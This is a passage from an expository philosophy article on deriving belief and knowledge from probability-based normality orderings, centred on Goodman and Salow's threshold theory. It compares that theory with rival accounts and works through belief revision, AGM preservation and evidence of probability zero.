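The recipe works because the most normal worlds have typicality 1, so they are sufficiently more normal than *v* exactly when the probability that things are more normal than in *v* is at least *t*. By the chaining rule, if any open world is sufficiently more normal than *v*, the most normal worlds are too. Therefore, a person can disregard an answer exactly when the total probability of the more probable answers is at least *t*.

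It follows that everything a person believes has a probability of at least *t*. If the person disregards some answers, consider the most probable of these. All the answers more probable than this one are still in the belief set, and their total probability is at least *t*. High probability is therefore necessary for belief but, contrary to the Lockean thesis, not sufficient. In a fair lottery, all the tickets are equally likely to win, so if the question is which ticket will win, a person cannot disregard any of them.

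John Cantwell and Hans Rott proposed an equivalent account of belief in 2019, and Frank Hong independently arrived at the same theory as Goodman and Salow. In this theory, any two worlds with the same evidence can be compared in normality, because any two probabilities can be compared. One world can also be more normal than another without being sufficiently more normal.

Goodman and Salow point out that the test for a sufficient difference still guarantees highly probable beliefs when the ordering is not derived from probability, provided that all the open worlds are comparable. This could help Smith with the host who expects all fifty guests. Suppose that each further absence makes the evening less normal, because it needs another explanation, and that the threshold is 0.95. The probability of at most eight absences is about 94%, and that of at most nine is about 98%. The host would then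 believe only that at most nine guests will be missing.

### Flipping for Heads

In Goodman and Salow's case *Flipping for Heads*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Let the question be which toss will land heads, and let the threshold be 0.99. Each toss is half as likely as the one before it to be the answer, so earlier answers are more normal.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Probability of heads on an earlier toss | Can you disregard it? |
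|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | No |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | No |
| 6 | 1.6% | 96.9% | No |
| 7 | 0.8% | 98.4% | No |
| 8 | 0.4% | 99.2% | Yes |

You therefore believe that the coin will land heads within seven tosses, which is 99.2% probable. You don't believe that it will land heads within six, because that is only 98.4% probable, which is below the threshold.

A Lockean with the same threshold would also believe that heads will come up within seven tosses. But the Lockean would believe too that the first heads won't come on the seventh toss, since this is also 99.2% probable. Together these beliefs entail that heads will come up within six tosses, which the Lockean does not believe.

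In general, one outcome is sufficiently more normal than another if heads comes at least seven tosses sooner. This ordering also determines what you know. If the coin will land heads on the first toss, your belief that heads will take at most seven tosses is knowledge. If it will land heads on the third toss, you still know under k-normality that heads will take at most seven tosses, but with margins you know only that it will take at most nine.

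### How far belief depends on the question

As in the case of the ten coin-tossers, a coarse question allows precise beliefs about one subject but few about others. All worlds with the same answer are equally normal, so the total probability can reach the threshold after only a few answers. But every world with one of those answers remains compatible with the person's beliefs, including worlds where other matters turn out in very improbable ways.

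The choice of question can matter even when several seem natural. Suppose you draw a coin from a bag, with a probability of one half that it is double-headed and one half that it is fair, and you are about to toss it 100 times. If the question is which coin it is and exactly how each toss will land, all the sequences a fair coin could produce are equally probable. For any threshold above one half, you then cannot rule out that the coin is fair and will land heads every time. If the question is instead which coin it is and how many heads there will be, 100 heads from a fair coin is one of the two least probable answers, and you can rule it out. Goodman and Salow accept both results. After you see 100 heads, you can conclude relative to either question that the coin is double-headed.

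A detailed question can also favour some possibilities because they involve fewer events. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin either five or twenty times, and the question is exactly what sequence will result. There are 32 sequences of five tosses and over a million of twenty. If it is 95% probable that there will be five tosses, you can believe at a threshold of 0.95 that there will be five. But if it is 95% probable that there will be twenty, you cannot believe that there will be twenty, because each short sequence is far more probable than any long one. Goodman and Salow compare this to the way the results of classical significance tests depend on the rule for when to stop collecting data. The asymmetry disappears if the question is only how many tosses there will be.

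Questions of the form "Is p true?", which risk making knowledge too easy, also bring the theory close to the Lockean thesis. If the question is whether ticket 17 will win a 1,000-ticket lottery, there are only two answers, so with a threshold of 0.99 you believe that it will lose. The same is true of ticket 18 if the question is about that ticket. No single question gives you inconsistent beliefs, but if the question can change this freely, someone going through the tickets one at a time could truly say of each that you believe it will lose.

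Goodman and Salow do not yet explain how the context determines the question, but they suggest that judgements about what people believe can guide the explanation. For example, if people find it obvious that you believe your computer will turn on, then the question in the context where they say so must be coarser than which number it will display. This is a reasonable way to begin, but if theorists choose the question in each case to match their judgements about belief, those judgements no longer test the theory.

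The theory also takes the prior probabilities as given. In examples about coins and lotteries, they match the objective chances, but it is much less clear what prior probability a kidnapping or a law of nature should have. People who disagree about this will also disagree about which worlds are more normal.

### A lottery with unequal shares

Goodman and Salow point out an odd result of their own definition. Suppose that Alice holds 999 tickets in a fair lottery and that each of a million other people holds 1,000. The question is who will win, and the threshold is 0.99. Each of the others is more likely to win than Alice, and the probability that one of them will win is about 99.9999%. This exceeds the threshold, so you believe that Alice will lose. But the others are all equally likely to win, so you do not believe of any one of them that they will lose.

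The result looks worse if another entrant, Bob, holds 1,001 tickets and both he and Alice are going to lose. You can then know that Alice will lose but not that Bob will, although their chances differ by only two tickets in about a billion.

The problem arises because the test for a sufficient difference adds up the probabilities of many answers, regardless of how close any two of those probabilities are. Goodman and Salow suggest also requiring that the less normal world's answer be sufficiently less probable than the other world's. With a threshold of 0.99, it must be at most a hundredth as probable. Alice's chance of winning is almost the same as everyone else's, so you can no longer rule out that she will win. The result for *Flipping for Heads* stays the same, because the first heads is 128 times as likely to come on the first toss as on the eighth.

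The repair never lets people believe more than before, so their beliefs remain highly probable. It still leaves sharp boundaries. If everyone else held 1,000 tickets each, you could believe that someone with ten tickets would lose, but not that someone with eleven would. A boundary at a hundredth of everyone else's chance is still much easier to accept than one at 999 tickets.

In 2021 Goodman and Salow preferred the repaired definition and left it out of their main discussion only for simplicity. Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have since adopted a similar combination, with a separate threshold for the ratio. Goodman and Salow are ambivalent about the repaired definition in their later paper on belief revision, because the simple method of adding answers until their total probability reaches the threshold no longer works.

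### Ratios, stability and boldness

Three other theories derive belief from the probabilities of rival answers. In *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, Lin and Kelly (2012) count one answer as more plausible than another if it is more than a fixed number of times as probable. On their theory, people believe that one of the most plausible answers is true, so they reject an answer if the most probable answer is more than that many times as probable. Their main example uses a ratio of 3.

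Lin and Kelly chose ratios because evidence that only eliminates some answers does not change the ratios between the probabilities of the rest. A person can therefore revise their beliefs using only the plausibility ordering and end up with the same beliefs they would derive from their new probabilities. Lin and Kelly also allow different ratios for different answers, and weights that reflect how specific an answer is. For example, quantum mechanics is much more specific than the hypothesis that some other theory is true. Isaac Levi had stated the basic rule in 1996, but rejected it because he saw no justification for it in decision theory.

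Hannes Leitgeb's theory requires beliefs to have a *stably* high probability. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, defines a proposition as stable if its probability stays above some level, such as one half, given any evidence compatible with it. The evidence that threatens a proposition X most is that either X is false or one particular, improbable answer within X is true. So if the level is one half, X is stable exactly when each answer it includes is more probable than all the answers it excludes put together. (This ignores answers with no chance of being true.)

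In Ruth's case, the proposition that Tom is in traffic is not stable, because its probability is 40% and the other explanations together have 60%. The proposition that nobody has kidnapped him is stable, because each of the three other explanations is more probable than kidnapping, which has a probability of 1%.

Of any two stable propositions, one entails the other. Suppose that X and Y were stable, but X included an answer *x* that Y excluded, and Y included an answer *y* that X excluded. Then *x* would be both more and less probable than *y*, which is impossible. The stable propositions therefore form nested spheres like Grove's, so Leitgeb's theory also derives an ordering of worlds from probability.

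Mierzewski distinguishes two versions of the theory. In Leitgeb's 2013 version, a person believes whatever follows from the strongest stable proposition. In the version in Leitgeb's 2017 book, a person's strongest belief may be a weaker stable proposition. Choosing a stable proposition as the strongest belief amounts to choosing a threshold for the Lockean thesis. If Ruth's strongest belief is that nobody has kidnapped Tom, she believes exactly the propositions with a probability of at least 99%. The theory thus reconciles the Lockean thesis with consistency and closure, but only for thresholds that suit the person's probabilities.

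Levi's 1967 rule aims for the best trade-off between informative beliefs and probable ones. It compares each answer's probability with the average for all answers compatible with the evidence. A maximally bold person rejects every answer less probable than average. A more cautious person rejects only those whose probability is below some fixed fraction of the average.

### Believing the improbable

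Goodman and Salow compare these theories using *Flipping for Heads*, the computer example, and an example that Ian Hacking raised against Levi in 1967. In Hacking's example, you have 65 decks of cards. Thirteen are ordinary, and the other 52 are trick decks, one for each card, made up of 52 copies of that card. You pick a deck at random, and the question is which of the 53 types it is. The probability that it is an ordinary deck is 20%, and the probability of each type of trick deck is about 1.5%.

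The table shows what one should believe according to each theory, with the probability of the belief in brackets. In the computer case, the belief is about which number, if any, the computer will display.

| Theory | Flipping for Heads | Computer | Hacking's decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and Salow, threshold 0.99 | Heads within seven tosses (99.2%) | No view | No view |
| Lin and Kelly, ratio 3 | Heads within two tosses (75%) | It will stay off (0.001%) | The deck is ordinary (20%) |
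| Leitgeb, level one half | No view | No view | No view |
| Levi, maximum boldness | Heads within three tosses (87.5%), if there are ten answers | It will stay off (0.001%) | The deck is ordinary (20%) |

The differences in *Flipping for Heads* partly reflect the settings. With a ratio of 100, Lin and Kelly's rule also has you believe that heads will come within seven tosses. Levi's rule requires a finite number of answers, so the table treats all tosses from the tenth onwards as one answer. With this grouping, if boldness is set so that you reject answers whose probability is below a twentieth of the average, you believe that heads will come within seven tosses. If you instead distinguish the first 99 tosses and group only the later ones, the average probability falls and you believe only that heads will come within ten. Distinguishing extremely improbable outcomes therefore weakens your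 belief about the likely ones, which is strange. The other three theories give the same beliefs under either grouping.

On Leitgeb's theory, you can't believe that heads will come within any particular number of tosses. The probability that heads will first come on toss seven is 1/128, and so is the probability that it will come later. If you learned that the first six tosses had landed tails, the probability that heads will come within seven would fall to one half, so that proposition is not stable. The same argument applies to any other limit. Goodman and Salow credit this point to Kelly and Lin (2021), and note that Rott (2017) had raised a similar worry. *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* (Staffel 2015) also argues that rational belief can't be stably high credence.

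Leitgeb could reply that a coarser question avoids this result. Suppose the possible answers are that the coin first lands heads on toss one, on toss two, on toss three, on one of tosses four to seven, or on any later toss. Then the belief that it lands heads within seven tosses is stable. But it is hard to see why anyone would divide the tosses this way except to make the belief stable.

Lin and Kelly's rule and Levi's rule have the opposite problem, because they can lead to beliefs that are almost certainly false. In the computer case, the world where the computer stays off is about 100,000 times as probable as any world with a particular number. With any threshold ratio up to that size, Lin and Kelly's rule rejects every number, so you believe the computer won't turn on. Levi's rule has this result only at or very near maximum boldness, because each number is only slightly less probable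 than average.

These recommendations look even stranger once you draw a card from Hacking's deck. Suppose you draw the queen of hearts. Only the ordinary decks and one trick deck contain this card, and the trick deck is now four times as probable as an ordinary one. With a ratio of 3, you switch from believing that you have an ordinary deck to believing that you have a trick deck. Any other card would have had the same effect, so you could have predicted the switch before drawing. Levi's rule also requires the switch if you reject answers whose probability is below about 82% of the average. On Goodman and Salow's theory, such a predictable reversal is impossible with any threshold above one half.

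A higher ratio would avoid the problem with the decks, but not similar problems with longer sequences. Suppose you will draw 100 times from the bag that holds either five red and five black balls or six red and four black, replacing the ball each time. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the question is what the bag contains and what exact sequence of colours you will draw. The most probable answer is that the bag has six red balls and every draw is red, since each black draw makes a sequence from that bag less probable. With a ratio of 3, you believe that the bag has six red balls and that at most two of the 100 draws will be black. But even that bag would give 40 black draws on average, and the probability that your belief is true is less than one in 10¹⁸.

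Lin and Kelly could also use coarser questions, such as "Will the computer turn on?" or "Is this a trick deck?" Their rule would then have you believe that the computer will turn on and that you probably should not trust the deck. Goodman and Salow reply that the rule still does not guarantee that beliefs are probable, and that coarser questions can undermine the simple pattern of belief revision that made ratios attractive.

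Goodman and Salow also need a coarse question in the computer case, since with the detailed one you have no view on whether the computer will turn on. So all these theories need an explanation of which question is right. But a badly chosen question does less harm on Goodman and Salow's theory, because it can leave you without a belief you should have but cannot lead you to believe something your evidence makes very improbable.

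## How beliefs change with new evidence

Most theories that derive belief from probability violate AGM's preservation principle, that learning something compatible with your beliefs never makes you give up any of them. Goodman and Salow show that the principle holds whenever the normality ordering satisfies comparability, collapse (any world more normal than another is sufficiently more normal) and evidence-independence (new evidence removes worlds but never changes how the remaining ones compare in normality).

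To see why, suppose you learn p, which is true in some world u in your belief set. To keep all your beliefs, you must go on disregarding any world v that you disregarded before.

1. Since you disregarded v, some open world w is sufficiently more normal than v.
2. World w is not more normal than u, because by collapse you would then have disregarded u. So by comparability, u is at least as normal as w, and hence sufficiently more normal than v.
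3. World u is still open after you learn p. By evidence-independence, it is still sufficiently more normal than v, so you still disregard v.

If any one of the conditions fails, preservation can fail too.

### The biased bag

The strongest counterexample uses a bag that holds either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. It actually holds six red. You draw balls, replacing each one, until you have just enough evidence to believe that the bag is red-biased. The ball that gives you enough evidence must be red. Suppose the next ball is black.

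Drawing a black ball is compatible with your beliefs, because even a red-biased bag yields one 40% of the time. But one red ball and one black ball are no evidence that the bag holds more red than black. Your evidence was insufficient before these two draws, so it is still insufficient after them, and you should give up your belief that the bag is red-biased.

For example, suppose the two possibilities were equally likely at first and belief requires a probability of 95%. After 89 red and 60 black balls, the probability that the bag is red-biased is 94.5%. Another red ball raises it to 95.3%, and a black one then lowers it to 94.3%.

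The order of two independent draws from the same bag should not determine whether you hold a belief. This counts against defending preservation by saying that a belief, once formed, should survive a slight weakening of the evidence. If the last two balls had come in the opposite order, the probability would never have reached 95% and you would not have formed the belief.

Another defence of preservation is to deny that people should form beliefs about such chancy matters. Goodman and Salow (2021) reply in *Normality and Probability* that preservation would still fail. If you have no beliefs about how a coin will land, your beliefs don't rule out its landing tails a million times in a row. In any realistic case, seeing this happen would make you stop believing that the coin was fair.

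### Two scales

The bag example shows that preservation fails, but not which condition is responsible. In *Flipping for Heads*, the same ordering applies throughout and any two worlds are comparable, so collapse is responsible. At a threshold of 0.99, you always believe that heads will come within the next seven tosses. If the first toss lands tails, you give up the belief that heads will come within seven tosses of the start. If preservation held, you would keep that belief after each tails, and after six tails you would believe that the seventh toss will land heads.

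Measurement has the same effect. Suppose Bjorn has no idea what he weighs and steps on two scales that he has equal reason to trust. Goodman and Salow measure how abnormal a world is by adding the squares of the two scales' errors in that world. One world is sufficiently more normal than another if its sum is smaller by more than c², where c is a constant.

If the first scale reads y, Bjorn believes that his weight is between y − c and y + c. The second scale then reads z. If z differs from y, at least one scale is wrong. The sum of the squared errors is smallest if his weight is the average of y and z, and it is larger by 2d² if his weight is a distance d from that average. Bjorn can therefore disregard weights for which 2d² is more than c², so he believes that his weight is within c/√2, or about 0.71c, of the average.

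Let c be one pound. If the first scale reads 175.4, Bjorn believes that he weighs between 174.4 and 176.4 pounds. If the second scale then reads 176.4, he believes that he weighs between about 175.2 and 176.6 pounds. He has given up his belief that he weighs at most 176.4 pounds, even though the second reading was compatible with his earlier beliefs, which allowed the readings to differ by up to 1.41 pounds.

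In general, preservation fails when the readings differ by more than about 0.59c but no more than about 1.41c. Goodman and Salow estimate that a second weighing makes Bjorn lose a belief in this way about 37% of the time. They assume that the scales' errors are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution, and that c is set so that his beliefs are about 95% probable.

### Three friends

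Stalnaker gave an earlier counterexample in 1994, which challenges comparability instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* describes the original, which is about beliefs about the nationalities of Verdi, Bizet and Satie. Goodman and Salow replace the composers with three friends who each speak only one language.

Anna believes that Giuseppe speaks Italian and that Georges and Erik speak French. On Tuesday she learns that Giuseppe and Georges speak the same language, but not which one. She now has no view on which language they speak, but still believes that Erik speaks French. On Wednesday she learns that Giuseppe and Erik also speak the same language. It seems natural that she would now have no view on which language all three speak. If so, she has given up her belief about Erik, even though Wednesday's news was compatible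 with what she believed before.

An ordering that leaves some worlds unranked against each other can explain this verdict. Anna was originally wrong about Giuseppe if all three speak French, and about Georges and Erik if all three speak Italian. Suppose one world is more normal than another only if Anna's mistakes in it are some but not all of her mistakes in the other. Then neither of these two worlds is more normal than the other, and she cannot disregard either.

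Goodman and Salow doubt the verdict, because Anna could also compare the worlds by counting her mistakes. She made one mistake if everyone speaks French and two if everyone speaks Italian, so she should go on believing that Erik speaks French. A probability calculation supports them. Suppose that on Tuesday, Giuseppe and Georges are equally likely to speak either language, and Erik is 95% likely to speak French whatever the others speak. Then on Wednesday, Erik is still 95% likely to speak French.

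They also report an objection from Ginger Schultheis to the ordering with gaps. If Anna had learned on Wednesday that Giuseppe and Erik speak *different* languages, she would again have had no view on Erik. So on Tuesday she holds a belief that she would give up whether she learned that the two share a language or that they don't, and it is hard to see why she should hold it in the meantime. Comparability and evidence-independence together rule out such foreseeable losses, at least when there are finitely many things a person might learn. Giving up collapse alone is therefore a smaller departure from AGM than giving up comparability alone.

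### Learning what you already believed

Evidence-independence alone guarantees that learning something you already believed changes none of your other beliefs, but Goodman and Salow's probabilistic theory doesn't guarantee this. Suppose you wait until the experiment in *Flipping for Heads* is over instead of watching the coin. You believe that heads came up within seven tosses, and then a reliable witness tells you that it did.

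Before you heard this, you already disregarded the worlds with more than seven tosses, but your evidence did not exclude them. Now that it does, the probability that heads came within six tosses rises from 98.4% to 99.2%, which is above the threshold, so you come to believe it. A world where heads came on the first toss was always more normal than one where it took seven tosses, but it is only now sufficiently more normal.

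Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, think this should not surprise anyone who distinguishes evidence from inductive belief. What you had only inferred is now part of your evidence, and stronger evidence can support further conclusions. Your beliefs would not keep getting more precise, however. If you next learned that heads came within six tosses, the probability that it came within five would be only 98.4%, so you would not come to believe that it did.

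Many philosophers accept that if you would believe q on learning p, you must already believe "if p then q", in the sense that p is false or q is true. This principle restates the AGM postulate of inclusion. Roger White (2006) drew attention to a fact about probability that seems to support it. Learning p removes only worlds where p is false, and "if p then q" is true in all of those, so learning p never makes the conditional more probable and usually makes it less probable. It would be strange if learning p gave you your first good reason to believe the conditional.

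In the coin case, the relevant conditional is "if heads came within seven tosses, it came within six". It is false only if heads came on toss seven. You come to believe the conditional when you hear the witness's report, even though the report slightly lowers its probability, from 127/128 to 126/127.

Goodman and Salow reply that whether you can disregard toss seven depends on both its own probability and the total probability of the more normal outcomes, which the report raises. This reply is consistent with White's point about probability, but it works only if high probability is not enough for belief. On the Lockean thesis, which says it is enough, you already believed the conditional before the report, so the case is not a counterexample to the principle.

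The double-headed coin is a more important exception to the principle. Goodman and Salow point out that, relative to the most detailed question, you can conclude after 100 heads that the coin is not fair, even though you could not rule out beforehand that it was fair and would land heads 100 times. If the principle were correct, you could not learn from the tosses that the coin is not fair.

### A hundred coins

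You can also lose a belief by learning something you already believed. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses 100 fair coins until all of them land heads in the same round. You believe this will happen eventually, but not soon. With a threshold of 0.99, you might believe it will take more than 6 × 10²⁷ rounds but no more than 7 × 10³⁰.

The first round then fails, as you expected. The chances for the remaining rounds are the same as at the start, so your beliefs about how many more rounds there will be should stay the same. Counted from the start, both limits have moved up by one, so you no longer believe that the experiment will take at most 7 × 10³⁰ rounds, and you have a new belief about the lower limit.

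The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Goodman and Salow describe a passenger who has had the same bus driver every day for months. The passenger believes that the driver will still be there tomorrow, but will have moved on after enough years. These beliefs set an earliest and a latest time for the driver to leave. If each uneventful day moves both limits forward, that day has the same effect as a failed round. The passenger could avoid this by having no belief about tomorrow's driver, but that would make it hard to learn anything from repeated experience.

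To represent the 100 coins, Goodman and Salow need a question whose answers change with time. If the question were which round will be last, the first round would be the most probable answer, so you could not believe that it would fail. So they ask how much *longer* the experiment will take, and group the answers into "extremely soon", "an extremely long time from now" and "in between". This is a natural question to ask while waiting, but the theorist then has one more choice to justify.

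### Evidence that cuts across the question

When new evidence only rules out whole answers to a fixed question, it does not change how the remaining worlds are ordered by normality, but it may change which of them are sufficiently more normal than others. This weaker form of evidence-independence still prevents *reversals*: learning something compatible with your beliefs may make you give up a belief, but it cannot make you believe its negation.

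Evidence that separates possibilities within an answer can reverse a belief. Goodman and Salow imagine a deck that is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. The question is whether the deck is ordinary, and the threshold is 85%. You initially believe that it is ordinary, which is compatible with drawing the ace of spades. If you then draw that card, the probability of the trick deck rises to about 85.2%, and you believe that you have the trick deck.

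Under a finer question that also covers whether you will draw the ace of spades, you start out believing that you won't. Drawing it then contradicts your beliefs, so the case is no longer a counterexample. Goodman and Salow suggest that such cases are hard to identify because people who think about a discovery tend to adopt a question that takes it into account. They do not require this in general, because very fine questions can leave people with hardly any beliefs.

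A coarse question also allows foreseeable losses. In another of Goodman and Salow's cases, one of 101 celebrities on a hike has dropped a walking pole with fingerprints from a single hand on it. Michael Jackson wears a glove on his right hand and Beyoncé wears one on her left, so each could have left prints with only one hand. If every bare hand is equally likely to have left the prints, each of these two is half as likely as anyone else to have dropped the pole. With a threshold of 0.99, a photographer who finds the pole can believe that neither of them dropped it.

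If the prints turn out to be from a left hand, Jackson is as likely as anyone still under suspicion, and if they are from a right hand, Beyoncé is. Either way, the photographer gives up the belief, although its probability stays at 99%. Schultheis's objection to the ordering with gaps therefore applies here too, unless the question also covers which hand left the prints.

Other foreseeable losses of belief result from describing the evidence poorly. Suppose that Alex and Carole will both come to your party if they find a babysitter, which is 10% likely, and will otherwise toss a coin to decide who comes. The doorbell rings, and you are about to see which of them rang it. Learning only that Alex was coming, or only that Carole was, would raise the probability of a babysitter to 18%. With a threshold of 0.9, you would then give up your belief that they had found no babysitter, whoever you saw.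 But you also learn who rang the bell. Each was 50% likely to ring it whether or not they found a babysitter, so the probability of a babysitter stays at 10%. People make the same mistake in the Monty Hall problem when they ignore how the host chose which door to open.

The table shows which principles each theory guarantees. "The expected" means anything you already believed.

| Theory | Preservation | No reversals | No gain from the expected | No loss from the expected | No foreseeable loss | Inclusion |
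|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence-independence and comparability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence-independence alone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lin and Kelly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability with a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goodman and Salow, evidence fits the question | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
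| Goodman and Salow, evidence cuts across it | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Goodman and Salow, question changes with time | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lockean thesis, threshold below 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The rows for Lin and Kelly and for stability apply to evidence that fits the question. The table uses a simplified version of Leitgeb's stability theory. His own version can satisfy all of AGM because it lets the threshold change with the evidence.

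Even in the weakest theories in the table, learning something you already believed never makes you reverse a belief if the threshold is above about 0.62. On the Lockean thesis, for example, if you believe both p and q at threshold *t*, the probability of not-q is at most 1 − *t*. Learning p can raise it to at most (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*, which is below *t* for any threshold above 0.62.

### Losing knowledge

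If the ordering is fixed and any two worlds are comparable, whether new evidence can destroy knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Suppose the coin in *Flipping for Heads* will first land heads on the second toss. If knowledge is defined by k-normality, you know at the start that heads will come within the first seven tosses, but after seeing the first toss land tails, you know only that it will come within the first eight. If knowledge is defined with margins, you know only the weaker claim even at the start, so seeing tails doesn't destroy any knowledge.

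Goodman and Salow show that this holds generally. With margins and comparability, you know whatever is true in all the open worlds that are not sufficiently less normal than the actual one. New evidence can remove some of these worlds but cannot add any if the ordering is fixed.

Strangely, in Goodman and Salow's model of the two scales, Bjorn's knowledge after the first weighing can depend on what the second scale will read. If the first reading is perfectly accurate, he knows less with margins if the second will be off by any amount, and on k-normality only if it will be off by more than c. Goodman and Salow accept this because they find the model natural overall. Goldstein and Hawthorne's rival model avoids this result, but it allows new readings to destroy knowledge even with margins.

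If the ordering has gaps, meaning that some worlds cannot be compared with each other, margins no longer prevent the loss of knowledge. Suppose all three of Anna's friends speak French. On the ordering with gaps, Anna knows on Tuesday that Erik speaks French and loses this knowledge on Wednesday, with or without margins.

Knowledge defined with margins can also be lost if the ordering depends on the evidence. Suppose the coin landed heads on the first toss, and you know that it took no more than seven tosses to land heads. You then learn that it took either one toss or more than seven. The probability that it took no more than seven is now 98.5%, below the 99% threshold, so you no longer know this. You can also lose knowledge in the biased bag example. If the question is only whether the bag is red-biased, your true belief is knowledge on all three definitions, but you lose that knowledge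 when you see the black ball.

In the case of the 100 coins, you can lose knowledge by observing something you already knew. Suppose the experiment will end within the range you expect, so that you know both that the first round will fail and that there will be at most 7 × 10³⁰ rounds. After you watch the first round fail, you no longer know the upper limit. Someone who thinks knowledge can never be lost this way could deny that you knew any upper limit, but that would rule out much ordinary knowledge about the future. The case also counts against Williamson's view that all knowledge is evidence. If your knowledge that the first round would fail had already been evidence, watching it fail would have added nothing to your evidence about how long the experiment will last.

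## Evidence of probability zero

Goodman and Salow's probabilistic theory orders worlds by how probable their answers to a question are, given the evidence. The probability of B given A is usually calculated as P(A and B) ÷ P(A), which is undefined when P(A) is zero. Someone who learns such an A has no conditional probabilities from which to derive an ordering, so the theory does not determine what they should believe.

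A bare plausibility ordering avoids this gap as long as every non-empty set of worlds has a most plausible member. A person who learns A can then believe whatever is true in the most plausible A-worlds, however improbable A was. Ranking functions also avoid the gap, because they give every non-empty proposition a finite rank.

### Why the problem is hard to avoid

Rudolf Carnap's solution was to give every non-empty proposition a positive probability. Spohn points out in *The Representation of Popper Measures* (1986) that the problem returns when there are uncountably many possibilities. Fewer than ten mutually exclusive propositions can each have a probability above one tenth, fewer than a hundred can each have a probability above one hundredth, and so on. So one can list all those with a positive probability, but no such list can include every point on a continuum. If Bjorn's scale had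 a pointer that could stop anywhere, nearly all of its exact readings would have probability zero.

The problem also arises in finite cases. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, notes that evidence of probability zero is crucial in game theory, though it may seem to have little practical importance. To judge whether an unexpected move would be worthwhile, a player has to consider what an opponent would conclude from it, even if the opponent was certain the player would never make it.

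Conditioning on a piece of evidence gives its negation probability zero, so a person who has accepted the evidence cannot later retract it by ordinary conditioning. In *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals*, Harper extended the standard theory so that people could revise evidence they had accepted.

In 2021, Goodman and Salow dealt with the gap by requiring the probability of each answer to be defined given each possible body of evidence. This excludes evidence of probability zero on the usual formula for conditional probability, but such evidence could still meet the requirement if conditional probabilities were defined in another way. In their later work on belief revision, they require every possible body of evidence to have a positive probability, which excludes evidence of probability zero however conditional probabilities are defined.

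If the hand on Williamson's unmarked dial could appear to be in any of a continuum of positions, each exact appearance has probability zero before the glance, so neither definition applies when combined with the usual formula. For such cases, Goodman and Salow give each body of evidence its own probability distribution, without deriving it from a prior one. They add that these distributions should match the results of ordinary conditioning where possible. Ordinary conditioning is not possible here, so this requirement does not connect the distribution after the glance with the one before it. The theorist has to choose the later distribution separately, and a bell curve around the apparent position is a natural choice.

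### One coin, three repairs

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin onto a table and gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. There are two other worlds, with total probability zero, in which the coin lands on its edge and either rolls off the table or stays where it is. The person still thinks that if the coin did land on its edge, it would be 90% likely to roll off. The usual formula for conditional probability cannot represent this opinion, but each of three repairs can.

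*Popper functions*, named after Karl Popper, take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists the axioms, of which the most important is:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

When P(B | C) is positive, this equation determines P(A | B and C) as the usual ratio. When P(B | C) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(A | B and C) is, so the equation does not determine that value. The person can therefore give rolling off a probability of 0.9 conditional on the edge, even though the edge has probability zero.

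| Evidence | Heads | Tails | Edge, rolls off | Edge, stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Not heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

*Lexicographic probability* uses a sequence of ordinary probability measures. To find a conditional probability, one takes the first measure that gives the evidence a positive probability and applies the usual formula to that measure. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed this approach in 1991. Halpern suggests thinking of each measure as a hypothesis about how the world works. If something happens that had probability zero under the main hypothesis, the person discards that hypothesis and turns to the next one.

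The third repair gives the edge an *infinitesimal* probability ε, of the kind Spohn used to explain why ranks resemble probabilities. Because ε is not zero, we can divide by it, and the usual formula works again. The probability of rolling off given the edge is 0.9ε ÷ ε, or 0.9.

| World | First measure | Second measure | Infinitesimal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0 | (1 − ε) ÷ 2 |
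| Tails | 0.5 | 0 | (1 − ε) ÷ 2 |
| Edge, rolls off | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9ε |
| Edge, stays | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1ε |

If the person learns only that the coin did not land heads, the infinitesimal version gives tails a probability infinitesimally less than 1, whereas the other two give it a probability of exactly 1. After rounding to the nearest ordinary number, all three versions give the same conditional probabilities throughout the example.

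They also yield the same ordering of worlds. One world ranks above another if it would be more probable once the person learned that one of the two was actual. Heads and tails tie for first, followed by rolling off and then staying. Rolling off is nine times as probable as staying, but heads is infinitely more probable than either.

If belief requires a probability of exactly one, only infinite gaps affect what the person believes, and the worlds fall into two levels, with heads and tails above the two edge worlds. If the person learns that the coin landed on its edge, only the edge worlds remain, and the person has no view on whether it rolled off. In a finite case like this, the person believes something conditional on A exactly when it is true in all the A-worlds at the highest level that contains any, because these are the worlds with positive probability given A. The levels work like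 Grove's spheres, so belief of this kind satisfies all the AGM postulates, including preservation.

Under Goodman and Salow's rule, finite gaps also count. With a threshold of 0.85 and a question that distinguishes all four worlds, the person who learns that the coin landed on its edge believes that it rolled off. A Popper function can thus supply the conditional probabilities that the 2021 definition requires.

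None of this solves the problem of repeated revision, which, as Spohn observed in 1988, affects probabilities as well as plain beliefs. If the person accepts a report that the coin landed on its edge but might later stop accepting it, they need a new sequence of measures, which the old sequence does not determine.

### Where the repairs come apart

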